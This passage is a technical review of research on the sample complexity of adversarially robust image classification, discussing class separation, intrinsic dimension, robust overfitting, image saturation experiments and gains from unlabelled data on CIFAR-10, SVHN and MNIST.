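| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These distances exclude a few flawed images. SVHN has one image that appears twice with different labels and one that is very noisy, and Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images. Apart from these, no two images from different classes are close enough for the attacker to make them identical.

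Yang and colleagues also prove that if the classes themselves are at least 2r apart, some classifier makes no errors under any change of up to r. It labels each input with the class that has the nearest possible member. If an attacker moves a cat picture by less than r, the picture is still less than r from the class of cats and more than r from every other class.

This classifier requires the full set of possible cat pictures, but a learner has only examples. The learner can instead copy the label of the nearest training image. This works under attack if the test image is more than 2ε closer to some training image of its own class than to any from another class. The table lists only distances to other classes, so we can't use it to work out how many examples would be enough. On the chessboard of Li and colleagues, the points are also too far apart for an attacker to move two of them to the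 same place, yet robust learning takes exponentially many examples.

A sample also cannot show that the full distribution is separated, because even a large sample is sparse in high dimensions. In one of the Gaussian tasks of Dan and colleagues, the attacker can cancel the class means, so no classifier beats chance. The attack budget ε in that task is 0.108 at d = 3,072. Yet in a sample of 50,000 examples, the closest pair from opposite classes would typically differ by almost 4 in some coordinate, which is 18 times 2ε. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair from different classes is only 3.4 times 2ε apart, using the ε for that dataset.

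Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about distributions, while they measured only samples. They argue that any close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. But the rarity of close pairs doesn't show that a robust classifier exists, because in the Gaussian task an attack can defeat every classifier even when no two sampled points are close. People's ability to recognise attacked photographs is better evidence that one exists.

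ℓ∞ distance is also a lenient measure of separation, because a large difference in a single pixel is enough to make two pictures count as far apart. Xiong and colleagues note that the literature has no standard way to measure separation. They add that it is hard to vary separation and dimension independently, since removing features also removes differences between classes.

### The lowest possible robust error

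Bhagoji and colleagues turn these distances into an error rate using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best match between two distributions. They take 2,000 training images from each of two classes. They link images from different classes if the attacker could make them identical, then pick as many links as possible without using any image twice. A classifier under attack must get at least one image in each chosen pair wrong, so if there are m pairs, its robust error on the 4,000 images is at least m/4,000. Some classifier achieves exactly this error.

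For CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack, this lower bound is zero for budgets up to about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. For MNIST it is almost always zero until the budget reaches 0.5, when the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. Under Euclidean attacks the bound rises above zero at large budgets, but adversarial training fails at smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, training stopped converging once the budget exceeded 1.5.

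With more than two classes, the lowest possible error depends on which larger groups of images the attacker can merge, as well as which pairs. Suppose there are three equally likely images, each from a different class, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture. A classifier can be right half the time by guessing between the two possible labels if no single picture is within reach of all three, but only a third of the time if one is. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, record all such groups and find the lowest error by linear programming. They report that adversarially trained networks fall much further short of the optimum with many classes than with two. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, give faster algorithms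 for the same problem and test them on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Like the distance measurements, transport bounds are limited because they describe only the images in the sample. The bound from 2,000 examples per class would also be zero in the Gaussian task where no classifier beats chance. A bound of zero therefore means only that this method found no obstacle to robustness.

Estimates of concentration are more informative about the full distribution, because researchers can check them on held-out images. If a classifier gets 5% of images wrong, an attacker can fool it on every image within ε of the region where it errs. Of all the regions that contain 5% of images, the one with the fewest other images within ε sets the lowest robust error for any classifier with a standard error of at least 5%. This assumes that small changes never alter an image's true class.

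Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for such a region by drawing boxes around dense clusters of images and treating everything outside the boxes as errors. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, their best region contained 5.9% of images and had 18.1% within reach (inside it or able to enter it with a budget of 8/255). They also found a region to compare with the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which has a standard error of 12.7% and a robust error of 53.0%. That region contained 14.2% of images and had only 29.2% within reach.

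Prescott, Zhang and Evans obtained far lower figures in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) by using a simpler kind of region, everything on one side of a flat boundary. They looked for boundaries across directions in which the images vary a lot, so that few images lie just beyond them. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a region with 5.2% of the images had 6.3% within reach. For MNIST at 0.3, the figures were 1.25% and 1.75%. They also tested both methods on 784-dimensional Gaussian data, for which the correct answer, known from theory, is 84.1%. Their method returned 84.2%, while the box method found no region with less than 100% within reach.

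These results count against the argument from concentration. On these image sets, a classifier with a 5% standard error need not be vulnerable on most inputs. But the calculation places the classifier's errors in the most favourable region and assumes it is right everywhere else, including on every attacked image. A learner would need data to achieve this. Both groups say finding such a classifier may be much harder, and Mahloujifar and colleagues add that it may be infeasible.

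The Gaussian model would also pass this test. In the worked example at d = 3,072, about 5.5% of the data lies within reach of a region that depends on a single coordinate and contains 5% of the data. This increase is smaller than the one Prescott and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, yet robust learning in this model takes about five times as many examples as ordinary learning. Low concentration therefore does not rule out a gap in sample complexity.

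### How many dimensions photographs occupy

When data lie on a k-dimensional set, the number of points within a small distance R of a given point grows like R^k. Doubling the distance takes in 4 times as many points if k is 2 and about a million times as many if k is 20. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, use this to estimate k from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. If T_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from K neighbours is

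k ≈ 1 / average of log(T_K / T_j)

where the average runs over the K − 1 closer neighbours and over all images. Using between 3 and 20 neighbours, they get 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

The estimate rises with the number of neighbours used, and it is too low when the true dimension is high and images are scarce. Pope and colleagues tested it on pictures from an image generator whose input is a list of random numbers, so the true dimension can't exceed the number of entries they let vary. With 10 entries varying, the estimate was near 10 for pictures of one dog breed. With 64 and with 128, it levelled off at about 32 for a sample of 10,000 pictures. When they added 2,560 dimensions of random noise to CIFAR-10, the estimate rose only to between 136 and 197. The low estimates for photographs therefore describe their main variation and could miss many directions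 in which the images vary less.

Pope and colleagues also tried three other estimators on CIFAR-10 and got different results of 7, 11 and 96. They consider these less reliable because the methods did worse on the generated pictures. All of these estimates are still far below 3,072.

Pope and colleagues then tested whether ordinary learning depends on the intrinsic dimension or the pixel dimension. They trained networks to tell two dog breeds apart in generated pictures. At a fixed picture size, the networks needed more training examples to reach the same standard error when the pictures had more free entries. When the pictures were resized to between 16 and 256 pixels across, the number of examples needed hardly changed. The resizing used nearest-neighbour interpolation, which enlarges a picture by copying pixels and so adds no detail. They did not measure robust error, so the experiment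 does not show whether robust learning also depends little on the pixel dimension.

### How many dimensions a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared the dimension of real photographs with that of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as all inputs that it labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and change it step by step to raise the network's confidence until it passes 90%.

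They use two measures of dimension. The participation ratio depends on how evenly the variance is spread over directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal directions of the data, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For CIFAR-10, this equals 3,072 if the images vary equally in every direction and is close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one direction. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate is related to Pope and colleagues' method but uses only the ratio of a point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. On a k-dimensional set, this ratio exceeds t with probability t^(−k). The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with k, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their large values as lower limits.

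| | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepts as one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Inputs that the most robust networks accept as one class | about 250 | about 150 |

The often-quoted contrast between 20 and 3,060 dimensions mixes the two measures, but the difference is very large on either one. On ImageNet, the participation ratio is about 20 for the photographs in a class and more than 130,000 for the inputs that an ordinary network accepts. For CLIP, which was trained on an enormous collection of captioned images, the set of accepted inputs has more than 135,000 dimensions for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same number for a string of random letters. So a very large amount of ordinary training data doesn't by itself shrink this set.

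Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a set fills so much of the space of images that every photograph lies close to it. In a toy model where the set is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as its dimension rises to 3,072. They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random images, although nobody had trained them to reduce this dimension. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 across classes, and the sampled images looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratio was between 80 and 140 for three animal classes, and the samples were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse.

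The sampling method probably accounts for part of this correlation. The participation ratio of pure noise, estimated from a million images as in this study, would be about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. That network reaches high confidence after only tiny changes to the images, so its samples are almost unchanged from the starting noise. A robust network responds less to small changes, so the procedure must change the noise more. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect the network's robustness, and the comparison can't show that a lower dimension causes robustness.

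These measurements also describe networks that have already been trained, so they don't show how many examples the training needs. They do show that ordinary training barely constrains how a network behaves away from real photographs, where most adversarial perturbations lead.

### Replacing pixels with intrinsic dimensions

The Gaussian formula would predict a much smaller gap for photographs if it held for them with the intrinsic dimension k in place of the pixel dimension d. The table uses the range of estimates of k from Pope and colleagues.

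| Image set | d | √d | k | √k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 7–13 | 2.6–3.6 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 55 | 9–19 | 3.0–4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 13–26 | 3.6–5.1 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 26–43 | 5.1–6.6 |

If k is about 20, √k is about 4.5, a twelfth of the value calculated from CIFAR-10's pixel dimension. The predicted ratio would rise only 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet at the same budget, instead of sevenfold.

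The substitution is exact if a picture only copies each of 20 Gaussian coordinates into a block of pixels, since copying leaves the task unchanged. Even then, √20 is a poor guide to the ratio, because the √d law describes growth at large d. With the noise rule and the budget of 0.25 from the worked example, a direct calculation at d = 20 gives 3 examples for a standard error of 1% and more than 20 for a robust error of 1%. The ratio is about 7, higher than the 5 at d = 3,072, because the 1% target is close to 0.8%, the lowest robust error that even unlimited data could reach.

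A more basic problem with photographs is that the attacker can move them off the low-dimensional set. If the set were flat and had 20 dimensions, on average only 0.7% of the squared length of a random change to a CIFAR-10 image's pixels would lie along it. The rest would lie in directions in which the training images never vary, so those images provide no information about how a classifier should respond there.

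Whether this requires extra data depends on the learner. On a flat set, the averaging learner gives zero weight to the unused directions, so an attacker gains nothing from them. A network that starts from random weights may keep some weight there, which does no harm on ordinary images but lets an attacker add up thousands of small effects. Shrinking the weights in those directions would fix this without new examples. But the set of photographs is presumably curved, and its shape isn't given in advance. Learning which directions are unused at each point may take many examples, and nobody has proved how that number depends on d or k.

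A low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee a small gap, even if the learner knows the set. If the distance between classes in CIFAR-10 is taken as 0.212, the method that copies the label of the nearest training image is correct without an attacker as long as every test image has a training image of its own class within 0.212. An attack budget of 8/255 shrinks that distance to about 0.149. The number of examples needed to cover a 20-dimensional set grows with the 20th power of the factor by which the distance shrinks, so the attack multiplies it by about 1,100. That many examples would guarantee correct labels from a crude method, but convolutional networks learn from far fewer. The ratio for the same 20 dimensions can therefore be 4.5 or about 1,100, depending on how the learner uses them.

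## Experiments that shrink the training set or alter the images

Geometric measurements of photographs barely constrain the sample complexity ratio, so researchers have also trained networks on image sets of different sizes and compared the results. Schmidt and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind in 2018, alongside their theorems. Later researchers changed the images instead of the number of images, and found that robust accuracy can change a lot while standard accuracy hardly changes.

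### Training on subsets of three image sets

Schmidt and colleagues drew random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each larger subset contained all the smaller ones, so training on more images always added information. On each subset, they trained networks without an attacker and with attackers of several budgets. The training attack used 20 steps of projected gradient descent on MNIST and 10 on the other two datasets, while the test attack used 20 on all three. For each subset size and test budget, they plotted the best test accuracy across all training budgets and network sizes, to learn about the dataset rather than one model.

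On all three sets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more training images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, the only one of the three with hundreds of thousands of images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Training with the largest perturbation budget almost always gave the highest robust accuracy, even when the test budget was smaller.

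The levelling-off on SVHN is good evidence that robust accuracy keeps improving with more data after standard accuracy has levelled off. But the two curves level off at different heights, so they don't give the ratio of data needed to reach the same accuracy. SVHN is also unusual in that most of the images added along the curve are easy. According to *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), about 531,000 of its 604,000 training images belong to an "extra" set of easier pictures.

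Schmidt and colleagues graph these results but state no ratio. One can make a crude estimate for CIFAR-10 from the separate network in their introduction, which reached 47% robust accuracy after training on all 50,000 images. Ordinary networks typically reach 47% standard accuracy with something like 1,000 images, so the ratio is about 50 at a target of 47%. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. It is close to √d, which is 55, but that means little because the worked Gaussian example gave a ratio of 5 at the same dimension. No estimate is possible at a target of 87%, the same network's standard accuracy, because its robust accuracy never got near that level.

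Any ratio taken from such curves is rough because the curves flatten. A two-point error in robust accuracy changes the estimated number of images by about 40% where accuracy rises four points with each doubling of the data, but 16-fold where it rises only half a point.

The experiments on training subsets also don't test the √d claim, because Schmidt and colleagues never varied the image resolution. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have the same pixel dimension, and MNIST differs from both in much more than dimension.

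Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images on four other collections: handwritten characters, small pictures of clothing, photographs of celebrities' faces, and letters they generated from 1,000 fonts. They trained five networks at each size and averaged the results. Extra images improved a given model's standard accuracy without making the model less robust to ordinary pixel attacks. They conclude that a network can be both accurate and robust, for instance through adversarial training, but that this requires more examples. Their results don't convert directly into a ratio because they measured how often an attack fools the network on images it otherwise gets right, rather than the robust error.

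The full set of possible images is known for the generated letters, and successful attacks left this set almost at right angles. When Stutz and colleagues forced the attack to stay within the set, the failures behaved like ordinary test errors, which more ordinary training data reduces. This fits the earlier suspicion that the extra difficulty comes from directions in which the training images do not vary.

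### A different first layer

In the Bernoulli model, thresholding the input removes the gap. Schmidt and colleagues tried the same idea on real images by replacing a network's first layer with two fixed channels,

max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε))

where x is the pixel value and ε is the training budget, or 0.1 for ordinary training. A black pixel that the attacker raises to at most ε gives zero in both channels, so attacks on black pixels vanish as long as ε is below one half. Changes to white pixels still get through.

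On MNIST, networks with this layer reached good robust accuracy with significantly fewer images. At a budget of 0.1, adding the layer gave nearly the best robustness then known, with no other change to the architecture or training. The original network could have learned the same filters from the data, so the layer reduced what the network had to learn from examples without making it more capable.

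On CIFAR-10 the thresholding layer made no significant difference. Schmidt and colleagues expected this, because thresholding should help mainly when pixels are nearly black or white. A reviewer of their paper was not fully convinced that the Bernoulli model explains the MNIST results. The reviewer objected that the model treats pixels as independent within a class, which leaves out the relations between pixels that make a picture recognisable, and that rounding pixels to a few values had not improved robustness on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The second objection seems fairly weak. Rounding fails on photographs because many pixels lie so close to a rounding boundary that a small change pushes them across, and few MNIST pixels are that close to one.

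### How far a learning curve can be trusted

The thresholding result also shows why such curves give only upper bounds on the data requirement. Models without the threshold layer needed more data than robustness on MNIST actually requires. Subsampling experiments cannot rule out that a similar change to the model would lower the requirement for photographs.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports robustness close to the best at the time with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, along with unlabelled images. The total number of images did not fall in the same proportion, so the result tells us more about how many labels robustness needs than about how much extra data it needs.

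The choice of images in a subset can matter as well as their number. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses adversarial training on a mixture of normal and hard examples. In its theoretical model, adding hard examples raises standard accuracy on hard test inputs but lowers robust accuracy on them. This result applies to adversarial training, not to the best possible learner, but it means a random subset may give a worse curve than a well-chosen one of the same size.

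### Small networks and weak attacks

Robust classification seems to require a larger network than ordinary classification, and the effects of too small a network can be mistaken for those of too little data. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) trained three widths of the same network on all of CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

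| Relative width | Standard test accuracy, ordinary training | Robust training accuracy, adversarial training | Robust test accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.4% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 50.4% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 90.3% | 43.2% |

The narrowest network classifies ordinary images reasonably well, but it cannot fit even its training images under attack. It does no worse on test images than on training images, so more data would hardly help it. The widest network fits 90% of the training images under attack but does slightly worse on the test set than the network of middle width, which looks much more like a shortage of data.

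The CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues used for their subsets was about as narrow as the middle one here, so its size, as well as the number of images, probably limited its robust accuracy on the larger subsets. That would make the data requirement look too large. The network with 47% robust accuracy was a different, wider one that fitted its training set almost perfectly. For text classifiers, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models need fewer examples in adversarial training, though each round takes more computation.

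Weak attacks bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because they overstate robust accuracy and so make the data requirement look smaller. The 2018 experiments used 20 steps of projected gradient descent, two years before AutoAttack was released. If a stronger attack would lower every robust accuracy by four points, and accuracy rises by four points each time the training set doubles, then reaching a given accuracy takes twice as much data as the curve suggests. The published graphs are not enough to correct for this, because the overestimate of accuracy may differ between subset sizes.

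### Robust overfitting

A further difficulty is that adversarial training can make a network less robust on test images if it runs too long, whereas in ordinary deep learning it is usually safe to train for as long as possible. Rice and colleagues repeated a standard adversarial training run on CIFAR-10 and measured the robust test error after every pass through the data. The training procedure reduced the size of its weight updates after 100 passes, and the robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly afterwards. It then rose for the rest of the run and ended at 51.4%, while the robust loss on the training set kept falling.

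The same thing happened on the other image sets they tried:

| Image set | ε | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Rice and colleagues also set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose the stopping point, since using test images would bias the result. With a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, against 46.7% at the best point in the run. Other remedies did worse when training ran to the end. Masking out random squares in each image gave 48.8%, blending pairs of images gave 49.1%, and penalising large weights gave 55.2%. Reducing the update size more gradually only smoothed the rise in error. Wider networks reached lower robust errors but also overfitted.

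The CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues used in 2018 to illustrate a shortage of data had probably also trained for too long. Its robust accuracy of 47% is close to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues found at the end of training, and well below the 56.8% they found at the best point during training. With early stopping, fewer than 50,000 images should be enough for 47%, so the crude ratio of 50 is probably too high. But early stopping recovers only about 8 of the 40 points between the 2018 network's standard and robust accuracy.

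Robust overfitting probably distorts the whole learning curve, not only its last point. Small training sets are easier to memorise, and Ding and colleagues observed that adversarial training overfits on them. Ordinary training loses little or nothing from running too long. Schmidt and colleagues describe no early stopping, so their robust curves may be too low, especially for small training sets, while their standard curves are about right. That bias would inflate the ratio.

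Robust overfitting depends on which solution the training procedure finds as well as on the number of images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) followed test images that were classified robustly when the network's robustness peaked but were vulnerable by the end of training. The network still labelled the unaltered versions correctly because it had kept the useful features, but it had also memorised noise in the training set, which moved the decision boundary closer to these images. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that robust overfitting is avoidable in principle. If the classes are well separated and the data and perturbation budget meet certain conditions, infinitely many large networks fit the training set almost perfectly under attack and still have a good robust error on new inputs. The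 proof constructs these networks directly instead of training them, so it gives no reason to think that adversarial training will find one.

### Changing the images and keeping the labels

Ding and colleagues kept the number of images fixed and changed their pixel values. MNIST is nearly black and white and CIFAR-10 is not, so they made each set more like the other. They smoothed MNIST digits by averaging each pixel with its neighbours and keeping the average wherever it was brighter than the original. They saturated CIFAR-10 pictures by moving each pixel value x away from mid-grey:

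x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. Larger values of p push pixels towards 0 or 1, and in the limit every colour value is exactly 0 or 1. People can still recognise the altered images. Ding and colleagues trained and tested new networks on each version, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
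|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pure black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, no limit on p | 80.3% | 79.7% |

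Across the versions of CIFAR-10 from p = 1 to p = 16, standard accuracy stays within about 2.5 percentage points, while robust accuracy ranges from 33% to 79%. All these versions are made from the same 50,000 training images and have the same labels and 3,072 coordinates.

Standard accuracy holds up because saturation is reversible for any finite p. A learner could recover the original image, so the lowest possible standard error does not change. The lowest possible robust error can change because the attacker acts after saturation, and the same budget then allows different changes on the original brightness scale. At p = 8, the attacker can darken a pixel of original brightness 0.9 by the equivalent of 0.096 on that scale, three times the nominal budget. A pixel at 0.51 can move by less than 0.01, so the attacker can no longer push it across mid-grey.

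At p = 8, no attack within the budget can push a pixel across mid-grey, because the brightness values nearest the middle of an 8-bit image end up 0.125 away from it, four times the budget. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore gets the same input with or without an attack. Ding and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their table implies that such a classifier would have 80.3% robust accuracy, the standard accuracy on fully saturated pictures. So the high robust accuracies at large p are attainable against any attack within the budget.

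The same calculation shows a weakness in adversarial training at p = 4. If the budget were 0.2% smaller, rounding would again undo every attack and give 80.3% accuracy, compared with the 64.0% that adversarial training reached on these images. A learning curve for p = 4 based only on adversarial training would have suggested a need for more data, even though a better use of the existing 50,000 images would have raised accuracy by 16 points.

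Ding and colleagues looked for a simple property of the images that would predict robustness and did not find one. Distance between classes, which is greater for more saturated images, does not alone account for the change in robustness. When they rescaled versions of MNIST to have the same average distance between classes, robust accuracy was still 91.3% for smoothed digits, 94.6% for the original digits and 98.6% for pure black and white. The reduced room an attacker has within the valid range when a pixel is near 0 or 1 does not explain the change either, since letting the attack leave that range made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

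They also repeated some of the training with 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 images and with the full sets. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy was still rising at full size. On MNIST it levelled off at about 27,000 images, and on the smoothed versions of MNIST it levelled off at a lower accuracy. More smoothed digits would therefore not have closed the accuracy gap for these networks, which were limited by the training method or the task itself. Extra data also had different effects on pure black-and-white MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10, although thresholding is equally effective on both.

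These results make it risky to extrapolate from any one distribution. The Gaussian and Bernoulli models need the same amount of data for standard accuracy and different amounts for robust accuracy, but they are artificial and quite unlike each other. Gradually altering real images has a similar effect. Knowing that an image dataset matches the Gaussian model in dimension and standard difficulty is therefore not enough to predict how much data robustness requires. Extrapolating from CIFAR-10 to other photographs is also risky, because even brightening or darkening the CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera setting might, changed robust accuracy considerably but barely affected standard accuracy.

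Altering images can make them harder to classify after ordinary training but easier to classify robustly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, Ding and colleagues found 92.7% standard accuracy after ordinary training and 65.3% robust accuracy after adversarial training. When they reduced the pictures to outlines, standard accuracy fell to 88.3% and robust accuracy rose to 86.6%.

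### Learning curves from 2025 and 2026

A modern version of the 2018 experiment would compare how fast standard and robust error fall as the number of training images, n, grows. Suppose standard error fell in proportion to n^(−1/2) and robust error in proportion to n^(−1/4). Halving standard error would take 4 times as many images and halving robust error 16 times as many, so the ratio of images needed for robust error to images needed for standard error would quadruple each time the target error halved. If the exponents were equal, this ratio would be the same at every target.

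Recent work comes close to this comparison but does not make it. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images while varying the strength of the signal in them. Standard and robust test errors both fell as the data and the signal grew, but the attack was fairly weak and the study does not fit exponents to the two declines. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares many published vision models and finds that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. That average covers random perturbations, masks and common image corruptions, which are milder than worst-case changes, and the trend is in model size, not the number of training images.

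Theory gives some reason to doubt that robust error follows a simple power law. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies data whose variance falls off across directions as a power law. In the high-dimensional limit, the adversarial risk stays between two constants however long training continues. Such a curve has a floor above zero, so fitting an exponent to it requires estimating the floor first.

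## Experiments that add training data

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising when Ding and colleagues had used all the training images, so experiments on subsets can't show how it would change with more data. Since 2019, researchers have added unlabelled photographs from the web and pictures from image generators to the training data. The best robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 has risen from about 47% in 2018 to about 75%.

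The extra images may help because the original 50,000 lack information that a robust classifier needs, which would mean that the sample complexity of robust learning is high. Alternatively, the 50,000 images may already contain enough information, but adversarial training may fail to extract it. Learning curves would then overstate how much data robustness needs.

### Unlabelled examples in the Gaussian model

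The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues assume that every training example has a label. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that most of the examples in the Gaussian model can do without one. They use self-training, an old method with three steps:

1. Multiply each of the few labelled examples by its label, and average the results to get a first classifier.
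2. Use this classifier to guess a label for every unlabelled example.
3. Multiply each unlabelled example by its guessed label, and use the average as the final weights.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" sets the noise variance σ² to √(n₀d), so that n₀ labelled examples give a standard (non-adversarial) error of at most one third. If all examples are labelled, 4ε²√(n₀d) of them reduce the robust error to 0.1%. With only n₀ labels, self-training reaches the same error using 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled examples. Both results require d to be large compared with n₀/ε⁴.

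Self-training works because a linear classifier's decisions depend on the direction of its weights, not their length. If the first classifier mislabels a fraction q of the unlabelled examples, the final average contains (1 − 2q)θ instead of θ. This vector is shorter but points the same way, and the noise around it shrinks with more unlabelled examples.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, by Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, gives a similar theorem for the original noise level. One labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of 1%. In the worked Gaussian example at d = 150,528, a classifier trained on one labelled example predicts about 99% of the other labels correctly. About 15 unlabelled examples would then be as useful as 14 labelled ones.

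The sample complexity ratio counts examples whether or not they have labels, so these theorems change it by at most a constant factor. They do show that the extra examples needed for robustness in this model can be unlabeled, and unlabeled examples are usually much cheaper to collect than labeled ones.

Unlabelled data from the web may include examples irrelevant to the task, which Carmon and colleagues model as pure noise. If only a share α of the unlabelled examples is relevant, self-training needs 1/α times as many relevant examples, and therefore 1/α² times as many unlabelled examples in total. If half of the data is irrelevant, it needs four times as many.

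### Unlabelled photographs

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by searching the web for about 75,000 words. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the ten CIFAR-10 classes from everything else, and used it to pick 50,000 new pictures for each class, excluding any that closely resembled a test image. They labelled these 500,000 pictures with the predictions of an ordinarily trained network. They then trained a robust network on these pictures and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its predictions within the attack budget.

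The experiment was repeated on SVHN, where the labels of the 531,000 extra images could be hidden and later restored. The CIFAR-10 baseline in the table is a TRADES network from earlier work.

| Image set and budget | Training data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50,000 labelled | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50,000 labelled, 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
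| SVHN, 4/255 | 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 73,000 labelled, 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

On SVHN, unlabelled images improved robustness almost as much as labelled ones, as the Gaussian theorem suggests. On CIFAR-10, adding 100,000 unlabelled images improved robustness about half as much as adding 500,000. Standard data augmentation methods, such as masking out squares or distorting the images, brought essentially no improvement.

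The same 500,000 pictures raised an ordinarily trained network's standard accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 96.4%, and left its robust accuracy at zero. Robust training gained more, which suggests that robustness needs more data, but the difference is smaller in proportion. The standard error fell by a tenth, from about 4.0% to 3.6%, and the robust error by a sixth, from 44.6% to 37.5%. The ordinary network was also at a disadvantage because it learned from labels that another ordinary network had guessed.

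The SVHN results with true labels don't have that problem. Eight times as much data cut the robust error by 45%, from 24.7% to 13.6%, and the standard error of the same networks by 53%, from 5.3% to 2.5%. If both errors follow power laws, halving the robust error takes about 12 times as many images and halving the standard error about 7 times as many. The ratio between the two data requirements would then grow slowly as the target error falls. This inference is weak because it rests on two training set sizes, most of the added images are easy, and both networks were trained adversarially.

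### A ratio from the experiments with few labels

Uesato and colleagues got 32.5% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding 32,000 more images raised this to 54.1% without labels and 55.5% with them. On SVHN, with a small perturbation budget of 0.01, 1,000 labelled images gave 66.0% robust accuracy. Adding 60,000 more raised this to 84.4% without labels and 86.2% with them.

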